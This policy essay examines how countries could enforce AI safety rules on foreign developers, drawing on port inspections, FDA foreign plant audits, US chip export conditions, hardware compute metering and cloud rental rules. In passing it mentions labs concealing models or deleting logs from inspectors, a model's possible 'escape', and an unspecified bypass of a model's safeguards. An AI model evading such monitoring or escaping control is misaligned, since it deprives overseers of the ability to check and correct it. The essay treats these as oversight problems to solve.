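Port states can enforce shipping rules without the agreement of every flag state. Under the principle of "no more favourable treatment", they apply the rules even to ships whose governments rejected them. Fourteen countries with busy ports were enough to start the system. A group of countries with many AI customers could likewise agree on common tests without waiting for every developer's home government.

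Such a group could also keep a shared database, as port states do. Small teams like the EU's model evaluation unit could then use a common risk profile to focus on companies with unreported incidents, failed tests or auditors with a poor record. A low-risk ship may go three years without an inspection, but a developer may replace its model several times in that period, so AI inspections would have to be much more frequent.

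A ship has to dock to deliver its cargo, but a developer can serve a model over the internet to customers in Hamburg from computers on another continent, without placing anything in Germany that officials could hold. Detention, the most common sanction in shipping, has no real counterpart, because copies of the model elsewhere would keep running if the police seized a server in Frankfurt. The counterpart to refusing a ship access is ordering networks, app stores and cloud companies to cut off the service. Such an order would be a stronger deterrent if, as in shipping, one country's ban applied in 27 countries, because a developer that can do without German customers may not want to lose all of Europe and Canada.

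Even that would not cover a model that its developer never offers to anyone. A research model can do damage in a country where it is not offered, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, just as a tanker can damage the coast of a country whose ports it never enters.

Inspection would partly work for AI, since officials can test a finished model. But a ship arrives with its crew, logbooks and machinery on board. The most common single item in the Paris MoU's 2025 statistics, with 2,322 cases, was a fault in the ship's safety management, the procedures that the company and crew are supposed to follow. Inspectors can find such faults because they can question the crew and watch a drill. A model's developers don't arrive with it, so an inspector would need permission to visit the laboratory to see how they guard its parameters or what they let it do before release.

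## FDA inspections of foreign drug plants as a model for auditing AI laboratories abroad

American drug inspectors regularly get the kind of access abroad that officials would need to check a foreign AI laboratory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends staff into drug factories in India, China and dozens of other countries to read records, question workers and watch production. They have no police power there, but companies let them in because a factory that turns them away can lose its American customers.

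### From registration to import alert

A factory that makes drugs for the American market must register with the FDA and list its products. By the end of September 2025, 4,816 foreign drug establishments had registered, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. American law authorises the FDA to enter and inspect such plants at reasonable times, but the agency does not issue its formal Notice of Inspection abroad, except at American military facilities, as Sweeney notes in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025). In practice, an inspection abroad depends on the company's agreement.

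Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 351(j)), which Congress added in 2012, a drug counts as adulterated if the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry. Officials do not have to find anything wrong with the drug. Section 801(a) of the Act lets them turn away imports that appear to be adulterated, so the United States can enforce the penalty at its own border without anyone else's consent.

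An inspection can lead to a ban in five steps.

1. **Selection:** The FDA visits some plants before it approves a new drug and others after a complaint. For routine visits, it ranks plants by risk, using factors such as the type of drug, past recalls and the time since the last inspection.
2. **Visit:** Inspectors check whether the plant follows good manufacturing practice, the rules for making drugs safely and consistently. They examine materials, equipment, laboratory tests and records.
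3. **Written findings:** The inspectors list any problems on a document called Form 483, and the company replies. The FDA then decides whether the problems are serious enough for official action.
4. **Warning letter:** The FDA tells the company which rules it has broken and asks how it will put things right.
5. **Import alert:** Border officials may detain the plant's products without examining each shipment. The plant normally has to show that it has fixed the problems before the FDA lifts the alert.

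The FDA added 75 import alerts in fiscal year 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA 2024 report on the state of pharmaceutical quality*. Sites in China accounted for 39 percent of them, and sites in India and Europe for 13 percent each.

### Heparin and the 2012 law

In early 2008, American patients had severe allergic reactions to heparin, a common blood thinner, and some died. The active ingredient came from China, where someone had mixed in a cheaper substance that standard tests could not distinguish from heparin. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient because officials had confused the plant with another with a similar name.

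That year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for more foreign inspections, according to ECA Academy's *Challenges with FDA Inspections*. The FDA Safety and Innovation Act followed in 2012. Besides the penalty for refusal, it introduced risk-based inspection schedules and let the FDA demand records from a plant without visiting. It also let the FDA rely on inspections by capable foreign regulators, as it now does with EU regulators.

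By fiscal year 2015, the FDA was inspecting more drug plants abroad than at home, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). The pandemic later halted most inspections. GAO's figures cover only plants that make drugs for people, so they leave out many registered establishments.

| Location | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 | Plants on the FDA's list, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
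| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 |
| All foreign countries | 977 | 59 | 621 | 2,763 |
| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 |

At the 2023 rate, the FDA would need about four and a half years to visit every foreign plant once, and more than five years for those in China. On average, American plants would wait as long as foreign ones. The pandemic also left a backlog of plants that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected for five years. In 2024 the agency planned shorter visits to some low-risk plants so it could reach more of them, but the backlog still affected which plants it chose to inspect.

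The main obstacle since then has been staffing. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 inspectors for its general pool of about 230 posts and lost 105. MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025) reports that about a third of the agency's inspectors lacked the experience to inspect abroad alone. Inspectors leave because of constant travel, low pay, heavy workloads and poor training. Posts in the FDA's foreign offices are especially hard to fill. In June 2024, four of the seven posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant.

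Staff cuts have since affected other inspections. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that the FDA's inspections of foreign food plants had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, outside the pandemic. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that Sweeney, a senior official in the drug inspectorate, said the FDA had been unable to make routine visits to drug plants every two years.

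### Announced and unannounced visits

American plants usually get no warning of an inspection, while foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). No American law requires this notice, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out. Sweeney's reasons for it are that inspectors need visas, transport and translators, and that a wasted trip is expensive.

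Advance notice also gives a plant time to correct or hide its problems. Mary Denigan-Macauley, a GAO official, told Congress that inspectors who announce a visit are less likely to see how a factory normally works. RAPS reports that she also criticised the FDA for relying on interpreters provided by the plant. An inspector who doesn't speak the workers' language may not notice if the interpreter leaves something out.

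In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot in India and China to compare announced and unannounced inspections. It plans about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and 250 with no more than 72 hours' notice, some with less than an hour. It will compare the number and type of violations, the costs and the practical difficulties. Two inspectors go on each unannounced visit for safety, whereas most foreign inspections used to need only one.

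By May 2024 the FDA had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security had slowed the work in China. The early results from India concern logistics. FDA inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already at the plant. They also found one plant out of business and another where staff said they were not ready. The FDA sent both teams to other factories the next day and concluded that it did not need to redesign the pilot.

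The pilot has not yet shown whether surprise visits find more violations. It was about 61 percent complete in October 2025, and the FDA was still evaluating the results.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would use unannounced inspections more widely abroad and that its inspectors would refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies. It said that it already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance notice. The higher rate is a good reason to inspect foreign plants, but it does not show that advance notice helps plants hide violations, because the FDA may choose riskier plants to inspect abroad.

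Unannounced inspections have become a much larger share of the total where the FDA has resident staff. Its India office made 87 percent of its inspections unannounced in fiscal year 2026, up to the summer, compared with 47 percent the year before, according to the FDA (2026). The share for its China office rose from 19 to 61 percent. These offices conducted only about 11 percent of foreign inspections in 2019. According to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*, an FDA official said that inspections in India previously had to be coordinated through local authorities.

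The share of inspections in India that lead to the FDA's worst classification has also risen, from 11 percent in 2024 to about 17 percent now, according to a rating agency cited in Financial Express' *US FDA scrutiny threatens growth prospects of Indian drugmakers*. Surprise visits may have caused part of the rise, but the rate was around 23 percent in 2014, so it can also change substantially for other reasons.

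### When the country needs the drug

An import ban can harm patients if nobody else makes enough of a drug. Sun Pharma's factory at Halol was one of the first in India that the FDA inspected without notice, according to ECA Academy's *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*. Sun Pharma told its investors that the FDA put the factory on import alert in December 2022 but exempted 14 products, subject to conditions. The factory could keep shipping those drugs to the United States while border officials stopped the rest.

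A few months later, the loss of one supplier left American hospitals short of the cancer drug cisplatin, and some had to ration it. The supplier, an Indian company that had provided about half the market, had stopped production after an FDA inspection found serious problems.

The United States cannot easily replace its foreign suppliers. In March 2021, 73 percent of the registered plants that made active ingredients for American drugs were abroad, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*. A rating agency estimates that Indian companies supply about 47 percent of generic prescriptions in the United States. The United States buys 35 to 38 percent of India's drug exports, which gives most Indian manufacturers good reason to admit inspectors. But a manufacturer with few competitors can expect some leniency.

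A country that depends on a foreign AI model would have the same problem. Suppose hospitals in a small country use one foreign model to read scans and write patient notes, and the developer refuses an inspection. If the government blocks the model at once, the hospitals lose a system they use every day. It could instead follow the FDA's example by blocking the model for other customers and giving the hospitals six months to find a replacement. But if the country provides only 1 percent of the developer's revenue, even a complete ban might not persuade the developer to allow the inspection.

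Conditions on the exemption would also protect people less well than they can for a drug. The FDA can require extra testing, for example, to make an exempted drug safer for patients. But extra checks on the hospitals' scans would not stop someone from stealing the model from the developer's data centre.

The government could prepare by requiring hospitals to keep a backup AI model ready. Switching models should often be quicker than building a drug factory, but it helps only if the backup is good enough and its developer accepts inspections.

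### What an AI inspector would need to see

A country could adapt section 501(j) by treating a model as unsafe for sale if its developer delays, limits or refuses an inspection. This would go further than the AI Act, which gives the Commission no right to enter a laboratory abroad.

| Subject | What the inspectors would check | What the laboratory could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Whether the training runs on record account for the computing power used | A run on machines rented elsewhere |
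| Evaluations | Whether the original results match the report, and whether repeated tests give similar results | Failed tests, or the version of the model that failed them |
| Security | Who can copy the parameters, and whether anyone notices an attempt | A second site with weaker protection |
| Internal use | Which models the staff run, what those models may do, and what the logs record | A research model missing from the list, or deleted logs |

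Officials could do some of the auditing of foreign AI laboratories remotely, as they can under the AI Act. The FDA often used remote reviews during the pandemic, and some led to import alerts. But it does not count a remote review of records as an inspection, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026). For AI, visits would add most to audits of security and internal use, because inspectors could question engineers separately and see which systems the engineers actually use.

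False records are a danger in both industries. National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026) reports that in 2026 the FDA found that a foreign drug-testing laboratory had systematically destroyed its analyses and backdated documents. A drug inspector can compare suspicious records with warehouse stock, but an AI inspector has less physical evidence, and an engineer could alter a log in seconds.

A regulator could make such changes easier to detect by asking for a digital fingerprint of each log every day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The regulator would not need to see the logs until the inspection, when it could check that they still matched their fingerprints. This would expose later changes, but not a log that was false from the start. To find an undeclared training run, inspectors would have to compare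 the logs with electricity use, cloud bills and chip purchases.

Inspectors could also check whether the model they inspected is the one on sale by fingerprinting its parameters at the laboratory and comparing the result with a fingerprint of the copy on the servers customers use. If those servers are in a third country, inspectors would need access there as well.

A drug factory makes the same product for years, so an inspection in 2026 gives evidence about the pills it will make in 2027. AI models change too quickly for an inspection to stay informative that long, so visits would have to be frequent. Inspectors who arrive after a training run can read about it but can no longer stop it or watch how the staff handle a problem.

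Inspecting AI laboratories abroad might be affordable because there are far fewer leading AI developers than drug plants. If four inspectors spent three weeks at each of 20 developers twice a year, the visits would take 480 weeks of work. That is about 12 full-time inspectors, before preparation and reports. Keeping inspectors could be harder than funding their posts. The FDA already loses inspectors over pay and travel, and people who can judge an AI laboratory's security could probably earn much more by working for one.

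Advance notice could also undermine an inspection, because a laboratory would need only a few hours to switch off a risky internal system or remove a model from a list. Inspectors who need a visa must tell the host government that they are coming, and it could warn the laboratory. Inspectors who already live in the country could avoid this, but the FDA has the most trouble filling those posts.

### Whether the host country would allow it

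China has accepted foreign inspectors in another sensitive field. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. A 2022 agreement gave it full access to the audit records of Chinese companies, which otherwise risked removal from American stock exchanges. The board's chairman went to Shanghai in October 2026 to watch inspections, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

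The threat of delisting worked because Chinese companies wanted to stay on American exchanges. A Chinese AI laboratory with few American customers has less to lose, and its government may consider its models important to national security. Inspectors who copied technical records could also violate the espionage laws that slowed the FDA's pilot.

*The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that in 2026 several Chinese technology companies declined to meet, or at least did not meet, a delegation from a commission that advises the US Congress on China. This is weak evidence of how the companies would treat a safety inspector, because the commission had called for tighter controls on technology exports to China.

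The United States might be just as reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Its export controls delayed the EU's tests of Mythos, even though those tests did not require a visit to Anthropic's offices.

When a host government refuses an inspection, the regulator could stop accepting the laboratory's own test results. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports that, after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, members of Congress have asked the FDA to reject Chinese clinical data unless the agency has recently audited the trial site. An AI developer whose results were rejected would have to let an approved outside tester examine its model before selling it. But a tester with access only to the model would learn nothing about the laboratory's security.

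### Trusting the inspectors with secrets

Drug inspectors see trade secrets too, and American law makes it a crime for them to reveal those secrets. A competitor that stole a drug recipe would still have to build a factory and get approval to sell the product, but someone who stole a leading model's parameters would need only enough computers to run it.

Inspectors should leave a model's parameters at the laboratory. They could run their tests on the laboratory's machines, with its staff present, and take away only the results and notes that both sides had checked. They would seldom need to read the source code, which some trade agreements restrict governments from demanding. The laboratory could still cheat by altering the machines, so the inspectors would need to bring some of their own test questions and choose which machines to use.

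A regulator from a friendly country might accept these terms, and a laboratory might trust it to keep them. But rules about files can't stop an inspector from remembering how a laboratory trains its models, and an American developer would have good reason to fear that a Chinese inspector would take that knowledge home. Rival countries could instead ask a third country to send the inspectors. The FDA already uses reports from European inspectors who have visited plants in India and China.

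## Attaching safety conditions to exports of advanced AI chips

A laboratory with no American customers can turn away an American inspector without losing sales, but it may still need chips that American companies design. The US government decides who may buy those chips. It has tightened its controls on them since October 2022 and attached many conditions to their sale, and it could add a safety floor to those conditions.

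### How American export law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips were going.

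Many of these chips never pass through the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The version for advanced chips covers shipments to every country, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an Nvidia chip and a distributor sells it to a Brazilian company for its data centre. The chip has never been in the United States, but since November 2026 such a sale has needed an American licence. If the company later sells the chip to another Brazilian firm, that sale needs a licence too.

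The rule has force because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading chips that other companies can buy, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A buyer that loses its American licence therefore cannot easily order an equivalent chip from another country. Like the FDA's import alert, the penalty does not require a foreign court to enforce it, because BIS only has to stop the next delivery.

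### The conditions since 2025

A week before the Biden administration left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It divided the world into three tiers, as *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes.

- Eighteen close allies received preferential access to chips.
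- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none.
- All other countries faced a cap. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives it as 50,000 advanced chips, with more for buyers that met strict security requirements.

The cap was high enough for a country to train a frontier model. Nvidia's H100 can plausibly perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take about two months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law.

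The diffusion rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026.

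BIS started a separate programme for approved foreign data centres in October 2024. Operators that passed its checks could receive chips without a new licence for each shipment. The November 2026 rule abolished this programme too, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates negotiated a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN, which plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres, has similarly aligned itself with American technology policy. Since November 2026, exporting advanced chips to the Emirates has required a licence unless the US government has already approved every company in the transaction.

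For China, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse, provided the seller meets conditions such as these:

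- The chip must stay below two performance limits and already be on sale in the United States.
- Exports must not delay American orders, and shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The seller must also give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
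- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.

The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims, but it does not examine any AI model. The limit on shipments is relative to American sales, so Nvidia could double its sales of the H200 to China if it doubled them in the United States.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets the most recent conditions and has been in force since 19 November. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to restricted buyers, now requires a licence. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule also limits which foreign chip designers can use advanced factories freely and covers data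 centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### Security, advantage or safety

| Condition | Main purpose | Overlap with a safety floor | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers and caps | Limit rivals' computing power | None | Withdrawn |
| Security standards for data centres | Prevent theft and diversion | A secure site also protects models | Withdrawn |
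| Licence for closed model weights | Keep American models from adversaries | May encourage better security | Withdrawn |
| Gulf terms | Limit China's access and influence | No known duty to test models | Agreed, with licences for the Emirates |
| H200 terms | Protect American supply and limit China's capacity | Screening of customers | In force |
| Licences for five more countries | Prevent diversion | None | In force |

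These conditions mainly protect American security or commercial advantage. None of them requires the buyer to assess a model's risks, test it before use or report an accident. A company in a friendly country could meet them all and still train a dangerous model without testing it.

When BIS wrote the diffusion rule, it warned that AI could help people without expert knowledge make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It responded by controlling who could obtain the chips and models, but it left approved buyers to decide how carefully to develop their own models.

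### What a safety condition would say

BIS would probably not need a new law to require tests for weapons or hacking abilities, since it already cites these dangers as grounds for controlling chips. A duty to test for harms unrelated to national security or foreign policy would be harder to justify under the 2018 Act. Because BIS can issue such rules without consulting the public first, it could adopt a safety condition quickly, but a later administration could drop it just as quickly, as happened with the diffusion rule.

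Suppose a developer in the Emirates applies for 20,000 chips. Its licence could include these terms:

1. Before it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the developer sends BIS a risk assessment and a plan for testing the model.
2. It tests the model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it for other work, and again before release.
3. It protects the model's parameters and reports any theft, escape or other serious incident within 72 hours.
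4. It keeps records of what the chips are used for and admits inspectors.
5. It passes these terms on to anyone who buys or rents the chips.

Because they are attached to the chips, these terms would bind even a developer that never meant to sell its model to Americans.

BIS could punish a breach by refusing further chips, but this would not deter a developer that already had all 20,000. A safer approach would be to deliver the chips in batches, perhaps 5,000 every six months, and check compliance before each batch.

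The Emirates could object that the US government was demanding more of foreigners than federal law requires of American developers, who have similar duties mainly under state laws. Minimum safety standards in federal law would address that objection.

### Checking what the chips do

Current export controls give officials no technical way to confirm who is using a chip after its sale, or for what purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms that could help, some of which already work.

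Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, but these records don't cover chips that a developer owns. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model. But those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested whether the software works when a developer disguises its training.

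Electricity use can reveal a large computing site. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A modern cluster of 100,000 chips running at 150 megawatts would use a thousand times as much. Inspectors could hardly overlook such a site, but they could not tell from its electricity use alone whether it was training an AI model or simulating the climate.

A meter inside each chip would give better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Engineers have proposed two more secure designs. One adds a separate processor in a sealed casing to monitor everything the chip does. The other spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which lets the chip work only while it has a valid licence. Ten thousand such circuits, with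 up to 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

Neither design is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. If chip companies started in early 2027, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Meters would help inspectors find undeclared training runs. If a developer reports 10^26 operations and its meters show three times as many, inspectors could ask it to explain the difference. But the meters could not show whether the developer tested its model or reported the results honestly, so BIS would still need inspectors and access to the model.

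The licensing circuits could also give BIS power over a chip after delivery, since BIS could refuse to renew the licence of a developer that stopped reporting. Foreign buyers would have good reason to fear this, because an American official could shut down a data centre that a hospital or an army relied on. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, since no chip is likely to withstand every attack by a government. Buyers would more easily accept a chip that metered use but could not be disabled remotely, although BIS would again have only future deliveries to withhold.

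### Chips outside the conditions

Some developers can get chips without accepting any American terms. The number of chips diverted to China is uncertain, and trade figures are a poor guide to it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. According to the article, some of those chips probably ended up in China, but many served Chinese customers remotely from data centres elsewhere, which seemed legal at the time.

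At the rate assumed above, even 10,000 diverted chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month.

China also makes its own AI chips. BIS has tried to hold this industry back, and in December 2024 it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said China was rejecting the H200. If he was right, China was willing to give up better chips to build its own industry, and a safety condition on the H200 would have had little effect there.

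Developers also need fewer chips as algorithms improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that these improvements halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 6,250 in two years and fewer than 200 by mid-2032, the earliest date for widespread meters. The trend may not last that long, and the most advanced models will presumably still need far more chips. But for many years, chips without meters will be able to train models as capable as today's.

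Many of those chips are already in foreign data centres, sold without safety conditions. The November 2026 rule shows how BIS might add one later. Foreign owners now need a new licence if they start using installed chips to provide large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could similarly require a licence before an owner starts a large training run. Owners that wanted more American chips would have a reason to apply, but others could ignore the requirement.

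### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Critics of export conditions argue that the conditions drive customers away. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally, together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The Trump administration made a related argument for the H200 chip, saying that controlled sales to China would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". If foreign developers switch to Chinese chips, the United States loses both the sales and the chance to set conditions.

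For now, most buyers have few alternatives. According to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 percent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A European or Indian company could design its own chip, but the foreign direct product rule would probably still apply if TSMC made it. To escape American conditions, a buyer would need a chip made without American technology. That probably means a Chinese chip, and China may not have many to spare.

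Buyers may also object less to a duty to test models, which takes a developer some time and money, than to a cap on chips, which limits how far it can grow, or a sudden ban, which can ruin it. The Emirates accepted limits on their dealings with China, a bigger political concession than safety tests would be. A published condition that applied equally to every buyer would therefore probably drive few away. The risk of losing buyers will grow as Chinese chips improve, and it is already highest in China, where the government wants independence from American suppliers whatever the terms.

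### Controlling the models themselves

In June 2026 the United States went beyond chips and restricted access to finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Reports suggest someone had found a way around the models' safeguards and exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

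Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such controls can leave allies worse defended. Anthropic had reported that a preview of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attacker could use those flaws to break in, but a software company or a hospital's security team could use the findings to fix them first. When the United States withdraws a model from everyone abroad, attackers and defenders there both lose access to it.

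Attackers may find a substitute more easily than defenders. In July 2026, British and American government testers had the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. A criminal can retry after failed attempts, but a defender using a weaker model may miss the flaw that lets an attacker in.

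The loss to defenders is limited. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that older models can handle much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and deciding which repairs are urgent. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, which an organisation can fix without advanced AI. A short delay may therefore do little harm to a hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates. It would matter more to companies that write widely used software, because they need to find new flaws before attackers do.

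The government could reduce the damage by licensing trusted defenders in allied countries before it restricts a model, instead of two weeks afterwards. It could also limit the control to the model's parameters, as the diffusion rule did. Allies could then use the model over the internet while the parameters stayed in the United States, but an attacker could also gain access by opening an account under a false name.

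Neither version would impose minimum safety standards on foreign developers. Controls on models restrict what American companies may supply. A foreign laboratory that trains its own model on chips it already owns would have no new duties, and might gain customers who could no longer rely on an American supplier.

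## Conditions on renting computing power from cloud companies

A developer can train a model on advanced chips without importing them by renting time on chips in someone else's data centre, sending its code and data over the internet, and downloading the finished model. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them.

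Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes one such deal. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Other companies rented directly from American providers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips from Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*.

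A developer that owns its chips can keep using them after BIS blocks it from buying more, but a developer that rents needs the provider's machines until training ends. If the provider is an American company, or its data centre is in the United States, the American government can order the provider to stop serving a customer in any country.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules for American cloud companies under two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. The second, from October 2023, extended coverage to foreign customers who train AI on American servers.

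Every provider would have had to collect each new customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was foreign, the provider would also have had to verify the identity of the customer and of any foreign individual who substantially controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. The provider would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to carry out the same checks, and a provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that did not.

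A provider would also have had to report a training run to the Commerce Department, and identify the customer, if it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Resellers would have had to report such runs too. BIS planned to set the technical threshold separately. The customer would not have had to test the model or write a safety plan.

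Finally, the Commerce Department could have barred a foreign person from American cloud services, or set conditions on that person's accounts. It could have done the same to customers from a whole country if many people there used the services for cyberattacks. Before acting, it would have had to investigate, consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. Any ban or condition would have taken effect 30 days after publication. The department could have acted only in response to malicious activity, so these powers would not have covered a laboratory that was merely careless.

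The proposal would have penalized providers, which American courts can reach. But it left out their foreign subsidiaries, so an American company's subsidiary in Ireland could have sold its own computing power without meeting the proposal's requirements.

BIS accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, removing the basis for the training reports, but left the 2021 order in place.

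### The Remote Access Security Act and the rule of November 2026

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS the broader power to license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations, as it does for exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

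A November 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit equals the combined power of about 758 H100 chips, by National Law Review's calculation. The computing power of INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would be almost seven times the limit.

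Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A chip supplier must also get details of how the data centre screens its customers. If the centre won't provide them, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers intermediaries. For example, a licence is needed when a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

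The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, but now claims much of that power under the 2018 export law. BIS also says that since 2023 an older rule has covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

| | 2024 proposal | Remote Access Security Act | November 2026 rule |
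|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | American cloud companies and their resellers | Depends on the rules BIS would write | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad |
| Customers covered | All foreign customers | Depends on the rules BIS would write | Companies tied to China and other listed countries |
| Safety duties for the customer | None | None known | None |
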